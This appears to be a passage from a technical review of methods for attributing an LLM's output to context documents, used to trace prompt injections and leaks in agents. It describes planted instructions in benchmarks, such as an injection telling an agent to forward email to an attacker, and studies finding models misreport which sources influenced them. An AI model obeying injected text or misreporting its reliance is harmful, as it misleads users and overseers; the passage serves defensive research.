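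Together, these speedups made scoring more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out, and 30 times as fast as generating the response. The loss of accuracy depends on how it is measured. When rankings were compared with the sentences that human annotators marked as important, the fast version lost 10% in mean average precision, which is higher when the important sentences are nearer the top. Liu and colleagues report that agreement with the large model's own leave-one-out scores fell more than agreement with the annotators.

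Both comparisons favor methods that find the few sources with high scores. An access decision usually depends on whether a restricted document's low score is correct, and a method can rank sources well and have a high overall correlation but still get that score wrong. For example, if the proxy learned the travel policy in training and the large model didn't, the proxy will score the handbook far too low.

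*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with a proven error bound, under a stability assumption. Even a perfect approximation would fail on repeated documents, as leave-one-out does.

### Searching through groups of texts

TracLLM aims to find the K texts that contributed most to a completion. After an attack, for example, an investigator could use it to look for which of several hundred passages caused a false answer.

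The search divides the context into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than K groups, and scores each group as if it were a single text. It then keeps the K best groups, splits each in two and scores again, until every remaining group is a single text. With 200 texts and K = 5, it begins with 8 groups of 25 and needs six rounds, with no more than 10 groups in any round. If each group's score is a Shapley value sampled from 20 orders, the total is at most about 1,160 runs, compared with 4,000 for sampling the 200 texts directly. For $n$ texts, the number of runs grows with $K \log n$ instead of $n$.

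The search does not save work on small collections. With ten documents and K = 5, it may have to score 8 groups and then 7 more, which is more work than scoring the ten documents directly.

#### How it combines scores

TracLLM also changes the Shapley average. When two documents are complementary, each makes a difference only in orders where the other is already present, so a plain average halves its score. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a document's marginal contributions. In one test with five planted documents, this change raised precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90.

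It also runs the search with two other measures, leave-one-out and the completion's probability when a text is the only one in the prompt. Each text gets the highest of its three scores, with leave-one-out scores doubled because they tend to be small.

These choices prioritize finding every responsible document over measuring how much each one contributed. In the redundant travel-claims case, a document raises the answer's probability by 0.89 if it comes first and by 0.01 if it comes second. The Shapley average is 0.45, while a rule that keeps only the largest contributions gives 0.89. Erring in this direction is sensible for security, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they cannot be read as shares of it.

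#### The guarantee and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that the search cannot miss any of the responsible texts if three conditions hold. First, the model produces the completion if and only if all of the responsible texts are present, or if and only if at least one of them is. Second, K is at least the number of responsible texts. Third, the Shapley values are exact, with a subset worth 1 if the model produces the completion from it and 0 if it doesn't.

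A group with no text from $T^*$ never changes the outcome, so its Shapley value is zero, while a group with such a text has a positive value. At most K groups can contain a text from $T^*$, so the search never discards any of those groups.

Real prompts can easily break the theorem's conditions. A completion may need one of two web pages together with a particular email, which fits neither situation. The model may already know the answer and produce the completion with an empty context. Other documents may make the completion more or less likely without deciding it. The tested version of TracLLM also uses probabilities instead of zeros and ones, and sampled Shapley values instead of exact ones. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect good results in simple attacks, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do. It also doesn't show that every listed text is responsible, because the list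 contains K texts even if only one mattered.

K is also a guess. If more than K texts matter, an investigator can remove the ones found and search again until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 searches on average.

#### Running times

Wang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on a server with four A100 GPUs and compared TracLLM with Shapley values sampled from 20 orders.

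| Context | TracLLM | Sampled Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, about 18,400 words | 645 seconds | 4,280 seconds |
| Wikipedia paragraphs, about 11,200 words | 404 seconds | 1,876 seconds |
| Meeting transcripts, about 10,600 words | 359 seconds | 1,703 seconds |
| 50 retrieved texts, three datasets | 96 to 144 seconds | 206 to 304 seconds |

The advantage grows with length, and at 40,000 words sampling took 18 times as long. But a minute and a half is the fastest time in the table, and it was measured on a small model. Wang and colleagues recommend TracLLM for investigations and debugging, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

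### Choosing the next subset from earlier results

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) uses each result to choose the next subset, whereas ContextCite chooses all its subsets without using earlier results. The term "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to good ones.

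Like ContextCite, the method assumes that each source adds a fixed amount, its weight, to the score. The score here is the completion's average log-probability per token. The method keeps a probability distribution over the weights, starting with a normal distribution centered at zero. In each round, it draws one set of weights from the distribution, builds a prompt from the sources whose drawn weights are positive, scores the completion, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Sources that clearly help therefore stay in the prompt, while those with uncertain weights appear in only some rounds. When the budget runs out, each source's average weight becomes its influence score.

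Pan and colleagues report that their bandit method needs up to 30% fewer queries for the same or better quality. On a question-answering dataset with Llama 3.1 8B, removing the three sentences that the method ranked highest after 40 queries lowered the average log-probability by 0.68. Removing KernelSHAP's top three lowered it by 0.61 after 40 queries and 0.67 after 60. After 100 queries, the bandit method no longer led, with a drop of 0.69 compared with 0.70 for KernelSHAP. In a separate timing test, 100 queries took the bandit method about 34 seconds per question through a commercial interface, so even 40 would be a noticeable delay.

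Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a good set of sources and miss a better one. The search is also adaptive and built to find the strongest sources quickly, so it is likely to use fewer queries on the weakest ones. Relabeling an answer requires good evidence about those weakest sources.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

All of these methods work best when the operator can get the model's probability for a given completion. Operators who host an open model can always do this. Pan and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces, including OpenAI's, offer token log-probabilities but that some providers don't. An interface that returns probabilities only for the tokens it has just generated is not enough, because the system needs the probability of the original text and the model may write something else after an ablation.

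One workaround is to score the completion with an open proxy model. The result then measures influence on the proxy, and the operator of a closed model may not have a smaller model from the same family to use as the proxy.

Another way is to generate new answers from the reduced prompts and compare them with the original. TracLLM does this for closed models using BLEU, a score that counts overlapping sequences of words. BLEU is a coarse measure for access decisions, since "30 days after the trip ends" and "60 days after the trip ends" share five of their six words. Tool calls are easier to compare, because a program can check whether the recipient and the amount are identical.

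Sampling also adds noise. If an answer has a probability near one half, estimating that probability to within ten percentage points takes about 100 generations. Leave-one-out on ten documents would then take 1,100 generations, each slower than a scoring pass. Always taking the most likely token removes the randomness, but the comparison then shows only whether the answer changed.

*MaxShapley* (2025) is designed to divide credit among the sources behind a search engine's answer without log-probabilities or repeated ablations. It used less than 7% as many tokens as KernelSHAP to reach the same agreement with human annotators. The Shapley values it is meant to match are based on a language model's judgments of answers rather than on changes in the completion's probability. This may be good enough for dividing credit, but it doesn't test whether the model would have given the same answer without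 a document.

The table compares the methods for n documents. "Scoring" means access to the probability of a completion that the system supplies.

| Method | Runs needed | Access needed | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one known group | 1 after the original | Scoring | No scores for single documents |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 (21 for 20 documents) | Scoring | Influence of documents that repeat each other |
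| Exact Shapley | $2^n$ (1,048,576 for 20) | Scoring | Difference between redundant and complementary documents |
| Sampled Shapley | About n per order (just under 400 for 20 documents and 20 orders) | Scoring | As for exact Shapley, plus sampling error |
| KernelSHAP | About 10n (200 for 20) | Scoring | As for exact Shapley, plus error in small samples |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the original tests | Scoring | Interactions between documents |
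| AttriBoT | Up to n + 1, with fewer or cheaper runs from its shortcuts | Control of the model's cache, or an open proxy | Accuracy of individual scores, and repeated documents |
| TracLLM | Grows with $K \log n$ | Scoring, or generated text with BLEU | Scores outside the top K, and the size of each contribution |
| Bandit method | 20 to 100 in tests | Scoring | Interactions, and probably precision for weak sources |
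| MaxShapley | No repeated ablations | Generated text | A direct test of what the model does without a document |
| Regenerating answers | About 100 per subset for an error of ten points | Generated text | Small changes in probability |

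## Can influence be read from attention, gradients or the model's own account?

The methods so far rerun the model with documents missing. Three other sources of evidence take less computation. The first is attention weights, which the model computes whenever it runs and which control how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The second is gradients, which come from a backward pass through the network and measure how small changes to the input would change the output. The third is the model's own answer when asked which documents it used. None of these directly measures what would happen without a document, so each can disagree with an ablation.

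### Attention weights

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. The updates use attention heads, many of which work in parallel in each layer. To update a token, a head compares the token's query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_j$ for each earlier token $j$, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

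$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. If three tokens have $\beta$ values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values $v_j$, in those proportions and passes on $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$.

The obvious influence score for a document is the average attention weight from the completion's tokens to the document's tokens, over all heads and layers. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports two problems with this average. The first is that attention concentrates on a few tokens, often punctuation such as periods, and the weights on the remaining tokens are mostly noise. The researchers suspect that models use these "sink" tokens to collect information about the preceding sentence.

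The second problem is that similar documents split the attention. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, a head must give them identical weights, so none can get more than $1/m$ of the attention. Five copies of a malicious instruction could therefore each look fairly unimportant.

### AttnTrace

AttnTrace changes the average to deal with both problems:

1. Draw a random 40% of the texts in the context.
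2. Run the model once on those texts followed by the original completion, and record the attention weights.
3. Score each text by the average weight of its five most-attended tokens.
4. Repeat this 30 times, add up each text's scores and divide by 30.

In a smaller context, a planted text competes with fewer copies. Dividing by 30 adds some noise, because a text appears in 12 of the 30 draws on average but may appear in 9 or 15. If two texts receive the same attention in each draw, one drawn 15 times scores 25% higher than one drawn 12 times. The noise is harmless when the planted texts score far above the rest, but it matters if a system compares a low score with a fixed cutoff.

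Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B. In the MuSiQue tests, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into a text of about 11,000 words, which they split into 100-word segments. In the HotpotQA tests, the context was 50 retrieved passages, and an attacker had written five passages for each question to support a false answer. They evaluated the five texts that each method ranked as most responsible. Precision is the share of those five that were malicious, and recall is the share of all malicious texts that were among the five.

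| Method | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Seconds | HotpotQA: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.8 |
| One text at a time | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170.2 |
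| Sampled Shapley | 0.68 / 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 145.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Gradient | 0.06 / 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.6 |
| The model's own citations | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.9 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate method in both tests and more than 15 times as fast as TracLLM. Its recall on MuSiQue was near the maximum possible, because it had only five guesses to find about six malicious segments per question. There were that many because an instruction that crossed the boundary between two segments made both count as malicious.

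The tests put leave-one-out at a disadvantage because the planted texts repeat each other. The tests are therefore weak evidence about a context with a single confidential memo. They also treat the attacker's planted texts as the right answer instead of measuring how much each text changed the completion.

A further test by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring effects. They planted an instruction three times, collected answers from several models, and used Llama 3.1 8B as a proxy to compute the attention weights. They then removed the five texts with the highest scores and ran the original model again. For GPT-5, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero. The five texts therefore mattered as a group, but at least two of them were not planted copies. The researchers report that the method also worked against an attacker who tried to keep attention away from the planted text.

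### Why high attention need not mean a large effect

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector a head passes on, but the vector itself may be small. In the example above, suppose the token with weight 0.67 has a value vector of length 0.1 and the token with weight 0.24 has one of length 2. The first contributes a vector of length 0.067 and the second one of length 0.48, so the token with less attention contributes about seven times as much to the head's output. Later layers may also make no use of that output.

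The weights also add up to one whether or not the model needed the documents. If the manager asks for the capital of France, the model's attention is still spread over the prompt as it writes the answer, and the staff handbook may get a good share of it. The weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a page made the answer more or less likely.

Attention can even point to the wrong document. By the time the model writes "30", its representation of each prompt token already contains information from the tokens before it. If the handbook comes before the web page, a token in the web page may carry the handbook's deadline, and attention to that token would count toward the web page. It is more dangerous when a trusted document follows an untrusted one, because the trusted document's tokens may carry the attacker's text, and attention to them would count toward the trusted document.

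### RTBAS and attention as a screen

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, use attention to decide which parts of an agent's history matter for its next step. To reduce the problem of weights that have no effect, they multiply each weight by its gradient. For input token $i$ and output token $o$, the score is

$$\sum_{h,l} \left| A_{h,l,i,o} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_o}{\partial A_{h,l,i,o}} \right|$$

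where $A_{h,l,i,o}$ is the weight in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the negative log-probability of the output token. If changing a weight would not change the output token's probability, the gradient is zero and the weight adds nothing to the score. The formula approximates the effect of masking the input token.

In an early check, Zhong and colleagues used a small open model, OPT-125M, to score 3,424 pairs of tool calls and inputs from agents that ran on GPT-4o and Claude. They divided each score by the highest score in the prompt. Among inputs that the call did not depend on, 74% to 86% scored below 0.2, depending on the agent's model. But so did 14% of the inputs that GPT-4o's calls did depend on and 44% of those that Claude's calls depended on, so a single cutoff would miss many real dependencies.

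RTBAS instead computes several statistics for each part of the history, such as the mean score and the 99th percentile, and feeds them to a small neural network that classifies the part as relevant or not. Zhong and colleagues trained the network on 40 labeled cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. The network was 81% accurate on held-out data. A second version of RTBAS asks a language model which parts are relevant.

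RTBAS takes the join of the relevant parts' labels, removes everything with a more restrictive label from the history, and runs the model again. This is safer than keeping the full history and dropping the labels of the parts considered irrelevant, for which an error rate of 19% would be far too high. Suppose the classifier wrongly decides that only the handbook matters for the travel-claims answer. The label is then (trusted, public), and the model writes a new answer without seeing the web page or the memo. The answer may be worse, but neither document can influence its content. A narrower leak remains, because the classifier works from the full history and a secret could affect which label it chooses.

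AgentDojo tests this with 629 pairs of tasks and attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent and a small open model, Phi-3-Mini, supplying the attention scores, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the security policy. Compared with an undefended agent, it completed about 3% fewer tasks under attack and about 7% fewer without attacks. It completed only 33% of the messaging tasks, many of which require the agent to act on web pages. In one case, the system did not track an injection because it was in text the user had written, which was labeled as trusted.

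The evidence on secrets is less favorable to attention. In 37 tasks that the researchers wrote, the attention version asked the user for unnecessary confirmation in 16% and wrongly proceeded without asking in 11%, which usually means that it removed data the task needed. The researchers also tested whether the system could predict which categories of private data, such as a card number or an address, each tool call used. The attention version got the whole set right 57% of the time, the same as a baseline that assumed every call used every secret. The language-model version got it right 70% of the time. Both versions took about twice as long as an undefended agent, partly because the attention version generates each step twice.

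### Geometric Information Flow

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Tokens are discrete, so a word like "memo" can't be changed slightly. Gradient methods therefore measure sensitivity to changes in the token's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the network. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to define a measure called Geometric Information Flow.

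#### From an embedding to a score

If we add a small vector $u$ to the embeddings of a span of the prompt, such as a sentence in the web page, the change passes through the network in three steps.

1. The hidden state from which the model predicts the next token changes by about $Ju$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the span's embeddings.
2. The output layer $W$ converts the hidden state to one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits therefore change by about $WJu$.
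3. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities $p$. How much a change in the logits matters at this step depends on the Fisher matrix, $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Combining the steps gives a matrix that measures the output's sensitivity to every direction of change in the span:

$$M = J^\top W^\top F\, W J$$

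For small $u$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and the old distributions is about $\tfrac{1}{2}u^\top M u$. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

GIF reduces the matrix to a single number in one of two ways. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are its eigenvalues, which are the sensitivities in independent directions, then

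$$\text{influence} = \mathrm{tr}\,M = \sum_i \lambda_i, \qquad \text{capacity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1 + \tau\lambda_i)$$

where $\tau$ is the variance of the random changes to the embeddings. The trace simply adds the sensitivities. The log-determinant gives less credit for extra sensitivity in a direction that is already sensitive. With $\tau = 1$, eigenvalues of 8 and 0 give a trace of 8 and a capacity of 1.10, while eigenvalues of 4 and 4 give the same trace and a capacity of 1.61.

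In an example from the paper, an agent screening job applicants obeys an instruction in one CV to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. By GIF's estimate, 82 bits flow into the recommendation from the instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from everything else.

Computing $M$ exactly takes thousands of backward passes for each output token, so Štorek and colleagues estimate the trace with random vectors. Each vector needs one forward derivative and one backward pass. In a test on 150 output tokens, the lowest setting ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.96, but the sizes of the scores were much less accurate.

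#### What the proof covers

The measure comes with a theorem. Let $U$ be a random change to the span's embeddings with variance $\tau$, and let $Y$ be the next token. Their mutual information $I(U;Y)$ measures how much seeing the token would tell an observer about the change. Štorek and colleagues prove that

$$I(U;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M) + o(\tau) \qquad \text{as } \tau \to 0$$

The proof was checked by computer in the Lean language. The theorem assumes the network is smooth near the prompt, so the error in the linear approximation grows at most with the square of the change. The trace gives a looser bound, $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\mathrm{tr}\,M$, which is adjusted for the random estimation.

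The term $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. The theorem does not limit this error at any particular $\tau$, so it covers only vanishingly small changes. Replacing "30" with "60" in the handbook jumps from one embedding to another, and deleting the sentence removes its embeddings. The theorem is correctly proved, but it doesn't bound the effect of either change.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that mentions a neighbor's name but not the home address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, while attention in the last layer gives it 9%. Štorek and colleagues describe the zero as a certificate. It shows only that, to a first approximation, tiny changes to the embeddings of this address would not have changed the output. A different address, or none, might still have changed the comment.

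#### Why certainty hides influence

The Fisher matrix makes GIF least sensitive when the model is most certain. Suppose only two answers are possible, "30" with probability $p$ and "60" with probability $1-p$. Then

$$F = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.000999 at $p = 0.999$, which is about 250 times smaller. The same change in the logits therefore adds about 250 times less to the score when the model gives its answer a probability of 0.999 than when it gives it 0.5.

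But a model may be certain because of a document. Suppose "30" has probability 0.999 with the handbook in the prompt and 0.05 without it. The handbook makes the answer about 20 times as likely, which gives a leave-one-out score of 3.0. Removing it changes the difference between the two logits by 9.85. Applied to a change of that size, GIF's approximation would predict a KL divergence of ½ × 0.000999 × 9.85², or about 0.05. The true value is 6.4, about 130 times as large. The Jacobian could make up for some of this by being larger where the model is certain, but the theorem doesn't require this.

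The problem mostly disappears if one only ranks spans, because the same Fisher matrix applies to every span that feeds a given output token. With two possible answers, it scales all their scores equally. The problem would fully affect a rule that relabels an answer when a document's score is below a fixed value, because confident answers would meet that condition most easily. Štorek and colleagues use rankings in their tests, on the grounds that the scores of different attribution methods are not on a common scale.

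#### Results

They recorded agents running on six open models in three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB test prompt injection, and MSB focuses on agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface. AgentDAM tests whether web agents reveal private data while using sites such as GitLab and Reddit.

For each tool call, a method ranked the input tokens by influence. The researchers computed the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the planted instruction or the private data, and tested whether it was higher in runs where the agent broke the policy. They summarized the results with AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a run with a violation scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance. AUPRC summarizes the share of alarms that are real as the system is set to catch more violations, and its chance level is the share of runs that contain a violation.

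| Benchmark (50 top tokens, mean of six models) | GIF AUROC | RTBAS AUROC | GIF AUPRC | RTBAS AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

In this comparison, "RTBAS" means a new implementation of the RTBAS method's attention scores, without the step that removes text and runs the model again. GIF did better on average in all three benchmarks. When the researchers looked at only the top five tokens, GIF's lead grew on AgentDojo and MSB but shrank on AgentDAM. The attention scores did better on AgentDojo with Gemma 4 31B, however, reaching an AUPRC of 0.79 against 0.38 for GIF.

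The AUPRC of 0.44 on AgentDAM means that, averaged over possible cutoffs, more than half of the alarms would be false. With Gemma 4 the figure was 0.14, no better than the 0.15 from attention scores that separated the runs at chance level. The evidence for GIF is therefore much stronger for detecting injected instructions than for detecting leaked secrets. Even the good figures depend on knowing in advance which tokens are the injection, whereas a deployed system would know only that a whole email or web page was untrusted.

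Some of the disagreements are errors in the benchmarks. In one AgentDojo run, the injected instruction was to forward a particular email to an attacker's address. The agent sent the attacker a different message, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the recipient's address to the injection, so its warning was correct.

A simpler gradient method, which uses only the chosen token's logit, came close to GIF on AgentDojo and MSB. Most of GIF's advantage over attention in those tests therefore seems to come from using gradients at all. In the AttnTrace tests, however, the gradient baseline was the worst method on long documents. The two studies used different gradient scores and tasks, so it's unclear which difference explains the contrast.

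Štorek and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in 2026, to read samples of the runs and name the influential tokens. Averaged over several cutoffs, GIF's AUROC was 11% higher than GPT-5.5's and its AUPRC was 12% higher. For each of the six agents' samples, GIF cost $15.98 on average and GPT-5.5 cost $147.90. The accuracy gap narrowed with more tokens. For the top 50, AUROC was 0.91 for GIF and 0.87 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better than GIF on the runs from Gemma 4.

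Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, so the operator of a closed model has to compute them on a proxy model. To test a small proxy, the researchers used Qwen 3 0.6B to score AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B. Detection accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But they measured accuracy after a language model had read the one to three highest-scoring spans and judged whether the action was acceptable. That judge can recognize an obvious injection whenever it is among those spans, even if the injection's score is badly wrong. The result therefore supports using a small proxy to find suspicious text, but it is much weaker evidence that the proxy's low scores are right.

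### Asking the model

A model can add citations to its answer with almost no extra computation, and Siddiqui and colleagues ask the model directly as a baseline method for choosing labels. But a correct citation may not identify what caused the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gives the example of a model that recalls an answer from training and then cites a retrieved document that happens to confirm it.

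Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether a model can identify the document that influences it most. Llama 3.1 70B answered 200 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, with about nine web documents for each, and named the document whose removal it said would change its decision the most. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "yes". On only 26% of the questions had the model named the document with the largest effect, compared with about 11% expected from picking at random.

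This was a hard test because the documents had little effect on this model. Naphade reports that including all the documents changed its probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average. On many questions the largest effect must have been tiny, so an arbitrary difference could have decided which document ranked first. The 26% is therefore weak evidence about cases where one document clearly determines the answer.

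Other studies found similar mismatches. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), researchers removed single news articles from a forecasting model's prompts. Over 1,303 removals, the change in the model's forecast and the change in its written reasoning had a correlation of only 0.215. In a *ProvenAI* (2026) example, a model was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the right two documents, but removing one of them had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning, also warns against taking a model's citations as sufficient evidence of how it reached a conclusion.

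#### Newer models

More capable models are not reliably better at this. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions where the user suggests an answer. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any outside information it had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but repeated it at most once in those four attempts, and as not influential if it gave that answer at least three times.

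Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also acknowledged 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did best, acknowledging 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

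These tests used suggestions from users instead of retrieved documents, and a model may have learned to be tactful about users' suggestions. Still, the models usually erred by omitting a real influence, so a system that relied on their accounts would often drop a label it should have kept.

### Training models to report what they used

Ablation can supply the training signal for better citations, so that a model learns from many expensive measurements and then cites cheaply. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) reward a citation for being both necessary and sufficient. If the model writes statement $r$ and cites the sentences $E$ from context $C$, the reward is

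$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{drop without the cited text}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{hold with only the cited text}} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The reward scores the cited sentences as a group, which helps with duplicates. In the redundant travel-claims case, where the handbook and the web page both give the deadline, citing either one alone earns zero because the other still supplies it. Citing both earns −0.05 − (−3.00), or about 2.94. The complementary case gives the same rewards. A model that learned to maximize this reward perfectly would cite both documents in both cases, whereas leave-one-out misses both copies in the redundant case.

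The reward doesn't penalize extra citations, since citing the entire context also receives a reward equal to the documents' total effect. Chuang and colleagues therefore limit citation length. They start with an 8-billion-parameter model that already writes citations, sample ten alternative citations for each statement, and keep the one with the highest reward. They then train the model on about 2,000 examples to prefer these citations to its original ones. When the rejected citation is shorter than the preferred one, they pad it with random nearby sentences so that the model doesn't just learn to cite more. Without this padding, the trained model's citations were less accurate and about 45% longer than with it.

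On a benchmark of questions about long documents, training raised the citation score from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100. Sampling ten citations again after training raised it to 79.1. ContextCite scored 68.9 with 256 ablations per statement. GPT-4o graded the citations by whether the cited text supported the statement, so the gains show that the citations supported the statements better. The paper doesn't report whether the trained model also became better at naming the documents that caused its answers.

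Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, trains a model on its own answers after correcting only the final line, in which the model names what it relied on. To make the corrections, CREDIT repeatedly removes each piece of outside information to determine whether it influenced the answer. The training data included retrieved passages, tool results and other models' answers as well as user suggestions. Balanced accuracy in four open models rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, higher than in any of the eleven frontier models.

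What the model learns depends heavily on the training examples. Training on user suggestions alone made the model's accounts less accurate for other kinds of information. Another approach taught a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answers. Even with CREDIT, an 8-billion-parameter model was wrong in about one case in six, mostly because it mistook agreeing with a source for depending on it.

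CREDIT also removes one piece of information at a time. If two web pages state the same deadline, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so by CREDIT's definition the model relied on neither. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with a single source and prompts with conflicting sources, but none with sources that agreed.

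## How accurate are the estimates when nobody is trying to deceive them?

No independent record exists of which documents caused an answer, so researchers check influence estimates against things they can compute or control, such as exact Shapley values, the effect of removing the highest-ranked documents, ablations not used to compute the estimate, and evidence they planted. Most of these checks test whether a method finds the most influential documents, but relabeling an answer depends on whether a low score is correct.

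### What accuracy can be checked against

With about ten documents, researchers can score every subset and calculate exact Shapley values. Comparing these values with estimates from a method that uses less compute shows how much accuracy that method loses. The comparison can't reveal problems with Shapley values themselves. For example, documents that repeat each other can get the same values as documents that affect the output only in combination.

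Removing the highest-ranked documents and measuring how much the answer's probability drops tests cause and effect more directly. But a method that finds the documents with large effects will pass this test even if it scores the rest badly.

ContextCite and similar methods fit a function to a set of ablations, so researchers can test how well the function predicts the results of ablations left out of the fit. This test uses all the weights, including the small ones. But if each of ten documents stays in the prompt with probability 1/2, the average test prompt is missing five documents, and only about 1% of test prompts are missing exactly one. The function can therefore predict well on average and still be wrong about the prompt that leaves out only the confidential memo.

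Researchers can plant evidence in a text and check whether a method finds it, but a method can pass this test without measuring influence. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence in texts of various lengths, ranked all the sentences, and kept the top 30%. Keyword search kept the hidden sentence every time. It never runs the language model, so a perfect result may show only that a method recognizes relevant text. The test also works only if the model used the planted sentence, and it gives no correct value for the size of the effect.

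### Cheaper methods against exact values

Nematov and colleagues applied two of these checks to the same questions. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a general dataset, and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical one. Each question came with ten documents: five that could contribute to the answer, four on the same topic that could not, and one irrelevant document. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions.

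KernelSHAP came closest to the exact Shapley values, with ContextCite just behind. Most methods agreed with the exact values about the most important document on more than 80% of questions.

For the removal check, the researchers searched all groups of k documents to find the group whose removal most reduced the answer's log-probability. They then measured what share of each method's top k documents were in that group. The table shows the results for Llama 8B on Natural Questions. Random picks would score k/10 on average.

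| Method | Runs | Top 2 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Sampled Shapley | 100 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Leave-one-out was far better than chance at finding the top two documents but only slightly better than chance at finding the top five. The other two models gave similar results, 0.60 and 0.61. Half of the documents could contribute to each answer, so several probably contained the same information, and removing any one of them would have barely changed the output.

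Exact Shapley values also missed about a fifth of the documents in the most important group. More computation can't fix this, because Shapley values aren't designed to measure the effect of removing one particular group.

#### When an apparent error may be correct

Nematov and colleagues also wrote 20 questions about fictional places and people for each of several relationships between documents, such as near-duplication. When two near-duplicate documents answered the question, the one that came first in the prompt got the higher score, and swapping them reversed the scores, an effect the researchers call position bias.

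The published example suggests the scores may have been right. One document described a greeting as "touching elbows" and the other as "the elbow-touch greeting", and in both orders the answer used the wording of the first document. The methods scored the exact words of the answer, so the first document probably did influence those words more. If so, the methods correctly detected a position bias in the model.

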